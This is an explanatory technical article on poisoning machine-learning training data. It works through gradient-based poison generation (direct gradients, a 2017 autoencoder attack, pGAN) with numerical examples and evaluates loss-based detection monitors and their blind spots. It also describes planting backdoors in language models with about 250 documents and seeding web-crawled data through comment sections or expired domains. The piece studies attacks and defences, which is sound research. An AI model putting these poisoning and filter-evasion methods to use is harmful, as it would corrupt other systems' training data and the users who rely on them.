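# Gradient-guided generation of poisoned training data and its detection by training loss

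## Background: poisoned data, gradients and training loss

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds examples to the training set or alters existing ones. A model trained on this data may make more errors, make an error on one chosen input, or behave well unless its input contains a secret pattern. The added or altered examples are called poisoned examples, or poisons.

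Attackers can make some poisons without mathematics. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe an attack on spam filters in which the attacker sends spam full of words from ordinary mail, so that a filter trained on those messages starts to reject ordinary mail as well. Attackers can also use gradients, which neural networks follow when they learn. An attacker who can compute the same gradients can work out which change to which example would do the most damage. Optimising every poison separately is slow, so since 2017 researchers have also trained a second network, a generator, to produce poisons in bulk.

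Training computes a loss for every example, which measures how badly the model predicts that example's label. Defenders can therefore check these losses with little extra computation and flag examples with unusual losses as possibly poisoned.

### Loss and gradients

In supervised learning every training example is a pair: an input x, say a photograph, and a label y, say "cat". The model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, the weights w. A classifier turns an input into a probability for each possible label, and its usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label in the dataset:

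ℓ(x, y; w) = −ln p(y | x; w)

Cross-entropy loss is 0.105 when a model assigns probability 0.9 to the given label, 0.69 when it assigns 0.5, and 4.6 when it assigns 0.01. The loss is zero at probability 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. It is calculated from the dataset's label, whether or not that label is true, so a model that correctly recognises a cat has a high loss if somebody has labelled the photograph "dog". Most attempts to detect poisoned data by its loss start from this fact.

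Training lowers the average loss over the dataset. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The training algorithm computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. One pass through the whole dataset is called an epoch.

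How much a single example changes the weights depends on how well the model already predicts it. A classifier computes a raw score for each label before it outputs probabilities, and the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the given label's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model assigns to that label. The derivative is −0.1 when p is 0.9 and −0.99 when p is 0.01, which is about ten times as large in magnitude. An example that the model already predicts almost perfectly barely changes the weights, so an attacker who wants a large change tends to need examples whose loss is high enough to notice.

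The same backward pass through the network can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry per pixel, which shows how much the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Ordinary training doesn't use this gradient because the data stay fixed, but an attacker can use it to decide how to change the data.

### The attacker's bilevel problem

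Write C for the clean training data, P for the poisons, V for a set of clean examples that the attacker holds back to measure the damage, and L(D, w) for the loss of a model with weights w on a dataset D. An attacker who wants the model to do badly in general has to solve this:

choose P to maximise L(V, ŵ(P)), where ŵ(P) is the w that minimises L(C ∪ P, w)

The attacker looks for poisons P that make a model trained on clean and poisoned data together do as badly as possible on clean data it has not seen. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) states the problem in essentially this form. It is a bilevel problem, because one optimisation (the victim's training) sits inside another. To change the model's answer on a single input, the attacker replaces the outer objective with minimising the loss of that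 input paired with the wrong label. Usually P also has to stay within limits, such as a small distance from genuine images.

The difficulty is that changing one pixel of one poison also changes ŵ(P), the weights at the end of training, and the only exact way to find the effect is to train the model again. A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, so trying a small change to each would take 784 training runs for a single step of improvement to one poison.

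In principle, attackers can use gradients to find effective poison more quickly. The chain rule links the poison to the loss on V through the final weights, but how those weights depend on the poison is determined by the whole of training. For support vector machines and other classical models, attackers could solve the inner problem exactly and differentiate the condition that holds at its optimum, instead of differentiating through the training run. Neural networks have too many weights for this to be practical, because it requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) cites a proof that even bilevel problems with a linear outer objective and a quadratic inner one are NP-hard, so no known efficient method solves all of them.

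Attackers therefore approximate the victim's training. Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced full training with a limited number of gradient steps and differentiated back through them. To avoid storing all the earlier weights, they recovered them by running the updates in reverse. Goldblum and colleagues note that this still uses a lot of memory, so the method made its poisons one at a time. A coarser approximation treats the victim's training as a single weight update. Generators can also save computation, because although training one takes a lot of compute, each new poison then needs only a single forward pass through a network.

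### What attackers want, know and control

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sorts poisoning by its goal. An **availability attack** lowers the model's overall accuracy, as the spam attack does. A **targeted attack** changes the model's output only on one or a few chosen inputs; Goldblum and colleagues describe a speech recogniser that misrecognises a certain digit when a certain person says it. A **backdoor** is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. In the first well-known example, BadNets (2017), the attacker added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned that class to anything with the patch.

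NIST notes that an availability attack usually shows up in ordinary performance metrics because it lowers accuracy. A backdoored model can still score well on a test set that contains no triggers, and a targeted attack may change only one answer in a million. Inspecting the training data therefore matters more against these two attacks.

Attackers also differ in what they control. Some can set both the input and the label, while others control only the input because somebody else does the labelling. For example, a person can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus software labels it. This restriction leads to clean-label poisons, whose labels look right to a person. They are harder to detect with a loss check because they lack the mismatch between input and label that made the loss high.

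Attackers also differ in what they know. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings, which is usually unrealistic but useful for measuring the worst case. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows almost nothing about the victim model, so they build a substitute, called a surrogate model, to compute gradients on and hope that poisons made for it also work on the victim. The attacker may also know the defence, and an attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. Against a loss filter, for example, the attacker might search only among poisons whose loss looks normal.

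### Getting poison into real datasets

Researchers long assumed that an attacker could tamper with training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated the cost of doing so in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M and COYO-700M are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user has to download the images. Some of the listed domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can serve any image from it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either dataset, but not their captions, which are fixed in the list. Six of the ten datasets they examined have since adopted integrity checks, which compare each downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original.

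An attacker may need to poison far less than 0.01% of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model, but 100 were not. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish when the input contained a trigger. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

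In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated an outsider who poisons training data without buying anything, by posting in public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a training set, which is within reach of automated posting.

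Web archives appear to contain little actual poison so far. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl, the public web archive used to build many training sets, for the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds AI crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate errors. They found 14 of its documents in the crawls of January to June 2026.

### When the defender measures the loss

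A loss belongs to an example and a model together, so the same poison can have a high loss at one stage and a low one at another. Take a cat photograph that an attacker has labelled "dog", and beside it a cat photograph with the right label. The probabilities here are invented, but typical of the pattern:

| When the defender looks | Clean photo: probability of its label, loss | Mislabelled photo: probability of its label, loss |
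|---|---|---|
| Before training, with a trusted reference model | 0.90, 0.105 | 0.01, 4.6 |
| During the first epochs | 0.70, 0.36 | 0.20, 1.6 |
| After the model has fitted the data | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.02 |

Before training, the defender can compute the loss of every example under a reference model trained on data the attacker never touched. The poison has not influenced this model, so a wrong label gets a distinctly high loss. But the defender needs to have such a model, and it has to be good, or the loss will be high on everything unfamiliar. The loss also measures only how predictable an example is. For a language model, it is the average cross-entropy over the words or word-pieces (tokens) of a text, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. Zhang and colleagues measured a median perplexity of 31 for Poison Fountain's text and 42 for a sample of curated web text, or about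 3.4 and 3.7 in loss per token. The deliberately wrong text was more predictable, although human annotators found defects in 70% of the text documents they checked.

During the first epochs, the defender can look for poisons using the loss of the network being trained, without a second model. The network first learns whatever lowers the average loss fastest, normally a pattern that many examples share. An isolated mislabelled cat contradicts the other cats, so its loss stays high while theirs falls. A backdoor can reverse this. If every poison carries the same patch and the same label, the patch is easier to learn than anything in the clean photographs, and the loss of the poisons may drop first. In either case, the defender has to measure the loss after the network has started to learn but before it has fitted all the examples.

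After training, a large network's loss on an example reveals little about whether that example is poisoned. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced all the labels in a training set with random ones. Deep networks still reached zero training error, even with standard regularisation methods such as weight decay and dropout. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so the networks must have memorised the examples one by one. A network that can memorise an entire dataset can also memorise a few hundred poisoned examples, and further training then pushes their cross-entropy towards zero, as it does for the clean examples. A linear classifier can't fit individual outliers in this way, so its loss at the end of training still helps distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones.

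### Filters and error rates

A high-loss filter flags or removes the examples with the highest loss, either everything above a threshold or a fixed share of the dataset. Trimmed-loss training, which NIST lists among the defences against availability attacks, applies the same idea during training by leaving the highest-loss examples out of the sum it minimises. A low-loss filter flags the examples with the lowest loss, usually early in training, on the theory that examples that are unusually easy to learn may be poisoned.

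Three figures describe how well either filter works. Recall is the share of poisons that the filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisons. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 100 poisons, and a filter flags 90 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 clean examples. Recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 5%, but precision is only 90 out of 585, or 15%, and it would be lower if poisons were rarer. A looser threshold catches more poisons but also discards more clean examples.

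The clean examples that a high-loss filter discards are disproportionately mislabelled or unusual. Removing the accidentally mislabelled ones does no harm, but the model had the most to learn from the unusual ones, such as a rare breed or a photograph taken at night. The filter can only separate poisoned from clean examples where their losses differ, and the attacker can partly control that difference. Whether the filter works against a given attack therefore depends on how the losses of poisoned and clean data compare when the defender measures them.

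## The 2017 autoencoder attack and its loss monitor

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017) published the earliest generator-based poisoning attack in Zhao and colleagues' survey, and proposed a loss check against it in the same paper, *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*. They had in mind systems that keep retraining on data they collect, such as speech recognisers on phones. In their white-box availability attack, the attacker knows the network's exact weights and can insert any image with any label into the training data.

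The 2017 paper tested two ways of making poisoned images. The direct gradient method adjusts the pixels of one image, while the generative method adjusts an autoencoder that outputs the image. Both methods score a poisoned image by the network's loss on clean data after the network has trained on that image.

### The direct gradient method

The direct method approximates the victim's training by a single weight update. The attacker starts with a trained network with weights w and a poison with input x_p and label t_p, usually a genuine image with a wrong label. Write ℓ_p for the poison's own loss and L for the total loss on a group of clean examples. One training step on the poison, with step size α, gives new weights:

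w′ = w − α ∂ℓ_p/∂w

The attacker then measures L at w′ and wants to know how it would change if a pixel of the poison changed. The poison affects the clean loss only through the new weights, so the chain rule gives

dL/dx_p = (∂L/∂w′)(∂w′/∂x_p) = −α (∂L/∂w′)(∂²ℓ_p/∂w ∂x_p)

The last factor is a mixed second derivative. The poison changes the weights by an amount proportional to ∂ℓ_p/∂w, and the mixed derivative measures how that amount varies with the value of a pixel.

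A model with one weight illustrates the calculation. The model predicts wx for an input x, its loss is half the squared error, and w starts at 1. The clean data are a single point with input 1 and target 1, which the model predicts perfectly, so the clean loss is 0. The poison has input 1 and target −1. The model predicts 1 for it, an error of 2, so the poison's loss is ½ × 2² = 2.

The gradient of the poison's loss with respect to w is the error times the input, (wx_p − t_p)x_p = 2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight falls from 1 to 0.8. The model now predicts 0.8 for the clean point, and the clean loss rises to ½ × 0.2² = 0.02.

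To improve the poison, the attacker multiplies two rates. The clean loss changes with the new weight at a rate of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the new weight changes with the poison's input at a rate of −0.1 × (2wx_p − t_p) = −0.3. Their product is 0.06, so a slightly larger input increases the clean loss. Raising the input to 1.1 lowers the weight to 0.769 and raises the clean loss to about 0.027. The poison's own loss also rises, from 2 to ½ × 2.1² = 2.205.

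The poison's loss rose, though the attacker did not aim to raise it, because the error on the poison determines both its loss and how far it moves the weight. The loss is half the error squared, and the weight moves by the step size times the error times the input. An attacker who can enlarge the input freely could move the weight just as far with a smaller error, and so a lower loss. For example, a poison with input 2 and target 1 has an error of only 1 and a loss of 0.5, but it moves the weight by the same 0.2. Pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits this method on images.

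### Finite differences and automatic differentiation

Yang and colleagues consider the mixed derivative too difficult to compute by formula or backpropagation, so they estimate the gradient by finite differences. They add a small amount to one pixel, update the network on the changed poison, measure the clean loss again, and divide the change in clean loss by the amount they added. After doing this for every pixel, they move each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the clean loss. They repeat this until the clean loss settles. In the one-weight example, adding 0.01 to the poison's input raises the clean loss from 0.02 to about 0.020607, so the estimated derivative is 0.0607, while the true value is 0.06.

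The estimate is accurate enough but slow to compute. The experiments used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. If the group of clean examples contains 1,000 photographs, improving one CIFAR-10 poison by one step requires the network to process about three million images.

Automatic differentiation, the technique that deep-learning software uses to compute gradients, makes the loop over pixels unnecessary. The MNIST network has about 51,000 weights, so the full matrix of mixed derivatives would have about 40 million entries, but the attacker doesn't need the matrix itself. They need only its product with ∂L/∂w′, and can get this in three steps:

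1. Compute v = ∂L/∂w′ by ordinary backpropagation from the clean loss.
2. Compute the poison's weight gradient ∂ℓ_p/∂w, multiply it entry by entry with v, and add up the results to get a single number.
3. Backpropagate from this number to the poison's pixels, holding v fixed, and multiply by −α.

In the example, v is −0.2 and the single number is −0.2(wx_p − t_p)x_p. Its derivative with respect to x_p is −0.6, and multiplying by −0.1 gives exactly 0.06. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, note that multiplying a matrix of second derivatives by a vector in this way has the same complexity as computing a gradient. They trace the technique to 1994.

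The back-gradient optimisation of Muñoz-González and colleagues extends the calculation to many training steps. Suppose the one-weight model takes two steps on the poison instead of one. The weight goes from 1 to 0.8 to 0.62, and the clean loss reaches 0.0722. The derivative of the clean loss with respect to the final weight is now −0.38. The attacker works backwards from the second step, where the mixed derivative is 2.6 and the contribution is 0.1 × 0.38 × 2.6 = 0.0988. Before going back to the first step, the attacker multiplies −0.38 by 0.9, because the second step shrinks any earlier change in the weight by a tenth. The first step then contributes 0.1 × 0.342 × 3 = 0.1026, and the two contributions add up to a full derivative of 0.2014.

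The factor of 0.9 comes from the curvature of the poison's loss. The one-step method lacks this factor because it has no later steps. Liao and colleagues criticise one-step approximations for discarding curvature, and note that differentiating through only a few steps biases the gradient. The direct method accounted for only the next update, and it also used far more computation than necessary to calculate that update's gradient.

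### The autoencoder and its reward

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through narrower layers. Yang and colleagues use one with layers of 784, 200, 200 and 784 units for MNIST, and one with six layers for CIFAR-10. They first train the autoencoder, then feed it a starting image and use its output, with a wrong label, as the poison. They update the target network on this poison and measure the loss on the clean group. Then they adjust the autoencoder, generate new poison, and repeat. Each round takes one update of the target network, whereas the direct method takes one for every pixel.

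Two signals guide the adjustment: a reward based on how much the clean loss has changed since the previous round, and the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the clean images. Yang and colleagues combine them into a weighted gradient, in which the reward determines whether the last change was good and the gradient gives the detailed direction. If the clean loss did not move in the direction the attacker wants, they penalise the change. They describe this combination in words, without a formula.

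On MNIST, the attacker runs the loop for many rounds, adjusting the autoencoder's roughly 350,000 weights to produce one poisoned image of 784 pixels. This first version of the generator is therefore mainly a different way to optimise one poison at a time, not yet a network that generates new poisons in a single pass.

### The 239-fold speed-up

The MNIST target was a small network with one hidden layer and an accuracy of 96.82% before the attack. The CIFAR-10 target was LeNet, a small convolutional network, with an accuracy of 71.20%. Yang and colleagues varied the number of clean examples used to measure the damage, which they call the group size. For each setting they recorded the average time to make one poison and the lowest accuracy that the target reached:

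| Dataset and group size | Direct method: time, lowest accuracy | Autoencoder: time, lowest accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 345.85 s, 8.84% | 3.88 s, 16.59% | 89 |
| MNIST, 100 | 36.18 s, 9.64% | 3.41 s, 17.03% | 10.6 |
| MNIST, 10 | 4.18 s, 9.67% | 3.84 s, 16.41% | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 3,447.8 s, 20.51% | 14.40 s, 20.74% | 239 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 580.70 s, 20.91% | 11.69 s, 20.88% | 50 |
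| CIFAR-10, 10 | 259.60 s, 20.81% | 12.56 s, 23.40% | 21 |

Both datasets have ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10%. The direct method reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to that level, and the autoencoder reduced it to within a few points of that. On CIFAR-10, the two methods reduced accuracy by almost the same amount.

The speed-up depends heavily on the group size. The direct method measures the loss on the whole group for every pixel, so it takes longer as the group grows. The autoencoder method measures it once per round, so its time barely changes. But larger groups added very little to the damage done by the direct method. On MNIST, the direct method with ten clean images lowered accuracy to 9.67% in 4.18 seconds. The autoencoder with a group of 1,000 took about as long, 3.88 seconds, but did less damage, lowering accuracy to 16.59%. On CIFAR-10, the two methods did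 nearly the same damage, but the autoencoder was about 22 times faster. It lowered accuracy to 20.88% in 11.69 seconds, while the direct method took 259.60 seconds to lower it to 20.81%.

Even that is an advantage over finite differences. Suppose, cautiously, that computing the direct gradient automatically takes as much computation as ten evaluations of the clean loss. Each step on CIFAR-10 would then take the equivalent of 10 evaluations instead of 3,072, a speed-up of about 300-fold, which is more than the largest in the table. Yang and colleagues timed the autoencoder and found it faster than testing pixels one at a time, but they didn't compare it with computing the same gradient automatically.

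### The gradient that the autoencoder receives

Yang and colleagues argue that their method computes the mixed second derivative "implicitly", because it takes one first derivative in the target network and another in the generator. They don't derive this, and it doesn't follow. The mixed derivative describes how the poison's pixels affect the weight update. The generator instead receives the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the clean images, which describes how that loss would change if the clean images changed, but the attacker does not change them.

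In the one-weight example, the two gradients have opposite signs. The derivative of the clean loss after the update is (0.8 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.16 with respect to the clean point's input and 0.06 with respect to the poison's input. An attacker who followed the first derivative would reduce the poison's input. Reducing it to 0.9 lowers the clean loss after the update from 0.02 to about 0.0146, making the poison less harmful.

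The reward could correct this mistake, because it penalises changes that lower the clean loss. A search that keeps only changes that raise the clean loss can find harmful poisons without the correct gradient, and the accuracies in the table show that this one did. Yang and colleagues did not test a generator that received only the reward, so it's unclear whether the gradients from the clean images contributed anything. To train a generator with the correct gradient, the attacker has to backpropagate the clean loss through the updated weights to the poison's pixels, and from there into the generator. Later attacks such as DeepConfuse do this by differentiating through the victim's update.

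### One poison per update

The drop from 96.82% to below 10% also depends on how Yang and colleagues trained the victim network. They injected one poison per attack and updated the network on that poison alone. Even a single mislabelled digit that they had not optimised lowered the MNIST network's accuracy to about 70%. Mislabelled digits don't cause such a collapse in ordinary training, because each update averages the gradients of many examples and later updates on clean data undo much of the harm.

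In the one-weight model, if the poison shares a batch with 99 copies of the clean point, its gradient is divided by 100, and the weight falls to 0.998 instead of 0.8. The clean loss is then 0.000002, ten thousand times smaller than at 0.8. Training on this mixture until the weight stops moving brings it to 0.98, with a clean loss of 0.0002. Training on the poison alone for equally long would bring the weight to −1 and the clean loss to 2.

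Yang and colleagues acknowledge that regularly retraining a much larger network could weaken the attack, and that accuracy might then fall less.

Later experiments support this. In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Zhao and Lao reimplemented the direct gradient method as a baseline for their own attack. They also trained on a single poison, but they kept the learning rate close to its value at the end of the clean network's training, so that large steps would not distort the comparison. The direct method raised the test error by only about 8 percentage points, even after 50 epochs, while their own attack raised it from 20% to about 70% on CIFAR-10 within 20 epochs. The networks differed from those of Yang and colleagues, so the learning rate may not explain the whole difference, but the result suggests that much of the original damage came from the size of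 the updates. Zhao and Lao did not rerun the autoencoder and only cite its reported accuracy drop of about 80 points on MNIST.

Their attack makes the poison more effective in a way that also makes it easier for a loss check to find. They change an image's pixels so that the network becomes more confident in the true class and less confident in a second class, then label the image as that second class. This increases the mismatch between the image and its label. In a two-class model, if the raw score of the true class exceeds that of the false label by 3, the poison's cross-entropy is about 3.05. Increasing the difference to 6 raises the cross-entropy to about 6.00.

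A more realistic test mixes the poison with the full clean dataset and trains a new network from scratch. Lu, Kamath and Yu (*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, 2022) ran this test on several attacks, though not on the 2017 autoencoder. With poison equal to 3% of the MNIST training data, mislabelled digits lowered a three-layer network's accuracy by 0.05 points. Poison made by back-gradient optimisation lowered it by 0.37 points and took 239 hours to compute. Earlier experiments had used only 1,000 training images, and Lu and colleagues found that larger training sets are harder to poison even when the share of poison stays the same.

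They also built their own generator, which resembles the 2017 one in outline. It starts as a trained autoencoder, takes an image and its label, and outputs a poisoned image. They compute the gradient differently, using the matrix-vector products described above to find how the clean loss depends on the poison through the victim's weights, including the curvature. After 15 hours of computation, this generator lowered the same network's accuracy by 1.50 points, about four times the drop from back-gradient optimisation in a sixteenth of the time. It produces all its poisons together, and its running time does not grow with their number. This comparison is better evidence for generators than the original speed-up, because back-gradient optimisation does not rely on finite differences.

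The damage also depends on how long the victim trains while the attacker prepares the poison. When Lu and colleagues kept the victim fixed while they trained the generator, the finished poison did only 0.02 points of damage to the three-layer network. The damage rose to 1.01 points with one victim update after each generator update, and to 1.50 with twenty. They recommend twenty, since people normally train a model until it converges before deploying it.

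Stronger attacks have appeared since then. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes one called Gradient Canceling, which lowered the accuracy of an MNIST network by 6.10 points with 3% poison. Clipping the values in the poisoned images reduced the drop to 3.25 points. Both drops are far smaller than the 80 points or more that Yang and colleagues obtained by updating a network on one poison alone.

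### The loss monitor

Yang and colleagues wanted a cheaper defence than testing the network's accuracy at regular intervals, so they use the training losses to decide when an accuracy test is worthwhile. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Train the network on the existing training data and choose two thresholds, one for the loss and one for the number of warnings.
2. When a new training example arrives, compute its loss. If the loss exceeds the first threshold, add one to a warning counter.
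3. When the counter exceeds the second threshold, measure the network's accuracy on a validation set.
4. If the accuracy is abnormal, raise an alarm. Otherwise reset the counter to zero and continue.

The monitor measures each loss before the network trains on the example, so the network has had no chance to memorise the poison. It counts suspicious examples but does not filter them out or record which ones they were, so after an alarm the defender still has to find the poisons and restore an earlier version of the network.

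Yang and colleagues justify the monitor by saying that poison has a high loss because the attacker maximises the loss, but these are two different losses. The attacker maximises the loss on clean data after the update, while the monitor measures the loss on the incoming example before the update. In the one-weight example, both rise because the poison has a wrong target. The argument therefore covers poisons with wrong labels, like all of those in the 2017 experiments, but not poisons in general.

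The evidence consists of one figure for MNIST, which compares normal and poisoned losses for a series of randomly selected inputs with artificial labels. The lowest poisoned loss is clearly higher than the highest normal one, even when the inputs are random noise. Yang and colleagues describe the plotted quantity as the loss "incurred by retraining" on these inputs, so it may not be the loss that the monitor would measure. They report no recall or false-positive rate, no threshold values, and no corresponding result for CIFAR-10.

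Without a false-positive rate, we can't tell how often the monitor would trigger an accuracy check. Suppose 1% of clean examples exceed the loss threshold and the defender allows 50 warnings, so the 51st triggers a check. Clean data alone would then trigger a check about every 51 / 0.01 = 5,100 examples, or about 12 times in one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images. If the validation set contains 10,000 images, the network would process almost twice as many images in each check as it had received since the previous one. Yang and colleagues' claim that the monitor adds little computation therefore holds only if false warnings are rare.

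If one incoming example in a thousand is poisoned and every poison exceeds the threshold, the counter fills slightly faster, and the check comes after about 4,640 examples instead of 5,100. Fewer than five of the 51 warnings come from poisons. At these rates, the monitor is close to a fixed schedule of accuracy checks, which it was meant to improve on.

A false-positive rate of 1% may also be optimistic for CIFAR-10, where the clean network misclassifies 28.8% of images. For each misclassified image, the network gives the correct label a probability of at most 0.5, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. With the loss threshold at 0.69, clean photographs would trigger a check about every 177 examples. The defender can raise the threshold, but will then miss poisons whose loss is moderately high.

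The monitor would probably catch the attack that Yang and colleagues carried out, through the high losses on clean examples that arrived after the poison. One update on one poison adds at most one warning. But the attack left the MNIST network with an average loss of 12 or more on clean data, so almost every later clean example would have exceeded any sensible threshold. The counter would have reached its limit after about fifty more examples, and the accuracy check would have confirmed the damage.

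A targeted attack, such as the one in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), has no such side effect. Even if its poisons trigger the accuracy check, the result can be normal. In a validation set of 10,000 images, one wrong answer changes the accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and the attacker's chosen image probably isn't in the set. After a normal result, the monitor would clear its warnings in step 4 and continue.

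Attacks on a whole class are easier to see, but an overall average can still hide them. In one of Zhao and Lao's experiments on CIFAR-10, in which half the training images were poisons, the attack made the network misclassify an additional 51% of trucks. Accuracy on every other class changed much less, and for some it improved. Overall accuracy across the ten equally large classes fell by about 5.5 points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a similar attack made the network misclassify an additional 62% of one class, which by itself lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. A defender who measured accuracy separately for each class would notice both attacks, but would need enough validation images in every class. Zhao and Lao consider periodic checks of accuracy or loss effective in principle against availability attacks, but resource-intensive, and they did not test them.

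Lu and colleagues tested a more direct use of loss by removing the 3% of training examples with the highest loss, as many as there were poisons, and measuring how much damage their generator still did. Their generator alters images but keeps the correct labels, so the attack lacks the mismatch that the 2017 monitor relied on. The filter reduced the accuracy drop from 2.79 to 2.56 points on logistic regression, a linear classifier, but only from 1.50 to 1.49 on the three-layer network. Lu and colleagues had not designed the generator to avoid high losses. Sever, a defence that looks for outliers in the examples' gradients instead of their losses, did somewhat better, reducing the drop on the same network to 1.32 points.

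## pGAN: a generator trained to avoid outlier detection

In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019) criticised the 2017 autoencoder attack because it gave the attacker no control over how conspicuous the poisons were. They proposed pGAN, an attack in which a single setting balances damage against concealment. pGAN assumes a white-box attacker who controls both the images and the labels of the poisons.

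### Three networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is genuine. The generator learns to raise this estimate for its own images, while the discriminator learns to lower it. pGAN adds a third network, a classifier, either a copy of the victim model or a surrogate for it.

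Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to mistake handwritten 3s for 5s. Every image from the generator then carries the label 5, and the discriminator compares these images only with genuine 5s. The classifier trains on a mixture of genuine digits and poisons, in which λ is the share of poisons. The three networks solve this problem together:

choose G to minimise, and D and C to maximise, αV + (1 − α)W

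V = E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))]

W = −(λ E[L(G(z))] + (1 − λ) E[L(x)])

G, D and C are the generator, discriminator and classifier, z is the random input, x is a genuine image, L is the classifier's cross-entropy loss, and E denotes an average. V is high when the discriminator distinguishes genuine images from poisons. W is the negative of the classifier's training loss, so maximising W is ordinary training for the classifier. In the MNIST experiments, the discriminator and the classifier each take four steps for every generator step.

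### The trade-off between looking genuine and doing harm

In the training algorithm, the generator minimises this quantity for each poison:

α ln(1 − D) − (1 − α)L

For example, the generator could produce two candidate poisons, A and B. The discriminator can't tell A from a genuine 5, and the classifier gives A's label a probability of 0.61, for a loss of 0.5. B has a discriminator score of only 0.1, which an ideal discriminator would give to an image nine times as common among the poisons as among genuine 5s. The classifier gives B's label a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.3.

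| | Poison A | Poison B |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator score D | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Classifier loss L | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Generator's objective at α = 0.1 | −0.52 | −2.08 |
| Generator's objective at α = 0.9 | −0.67 | −0.32 |

Lower values are better for the generator, so B is better at α = 0.1 and A is better at α = 0.9. They are equally good at about α = 0.75. At α = 1 the classifier has no effect, and pGAN becomes an ordinary GAN that imitates 5s. At α = 0 training does not reward the generator for realistic images.

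The switching point also depends on λ. The full objective multiplies L by λ, but the printed algorithm omits this factor. In the MNIST experiments λ is about 0.42, so including the factor would move the switch to about α = 0.56. Muñoz-González and colleagues found that a small λ produces weak attacks, because the generator then follows the discriminator almost exclusively. They recommend a large λ during pGAN's training even if the attacker expects to poison only a small share of the victim's data.

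### High loss on the poisons

The attacker's bilevel problem is to find poisons that raise the loss on clean data after training. pGAN's generator instead raises the classifier's loss on the poisons themselves. This takes much less computation because the gradient passes directly from that loss to the poisoned image, without the mixed second derivative that the direct gradient method needs.

But a poison can have a high loss and do no harm. In the one-weight model, a poison with input 0 and target 5 has a loss of 12.5 but doesn't move the weight, because its input is 0. Lu and colleagues tried a similar simplification on their own generator, making the attacker maximise the training loss that the victim minimises. The accuracy of their three-layer MNIST network then rose by 0.03 points, whereas their full method had lowered it by 1.50. When they tested pGAN on the same network, it lowered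 accuracy by 1.09 points.

This objective seems to help a loss check, because pGAN's generator is trained to produce poisons with high loss. In the 2017 attack, the high loss was a by-product of the poisons' wrong labels. Only pGAN's discriminator pushes the loss down, and it does so indirectly, since an image that passes for a genuine 5 will usually have a low loss when its label is 5.

### Damage on MNIST

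Muñoz-González and colleagues first attacked a classifier that distinguishes 3s from 5s. As a defence, an outlier detector filtered the data before training. The attack was strongest at α = 0.1, the lowest value in this experiment, where poisoning 40% of the training data raised the test error from 2.5% to more than 12%.

The 40% figure understates how much the attacker controlled. The training set held 500 images of each digit and the poisons replaced genuine 5s, so at 40%, 400 of the 500 images labelled 5 were poisons before filtering. Some of the extra error may come from the loss of genuine 5s, and the paper reports no control experiment that removes them without adding poison.

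A second experiment used all ten digits and 10,000 training images. The attacker trained pGAN against a surrogate trained only on 3s and 5s, and poisoned up to 4% of the data. At 4%, the share of 3s that the victim model classified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%. The overall error rose only slightly, as expected, because about a tenth of the test images are 3s and a 12-point increase on those adds only about 1.2 points overall. The 400 poisoned images are still a lot compared with the roughly 900 genuine 5s that a random sample of this size would contain.

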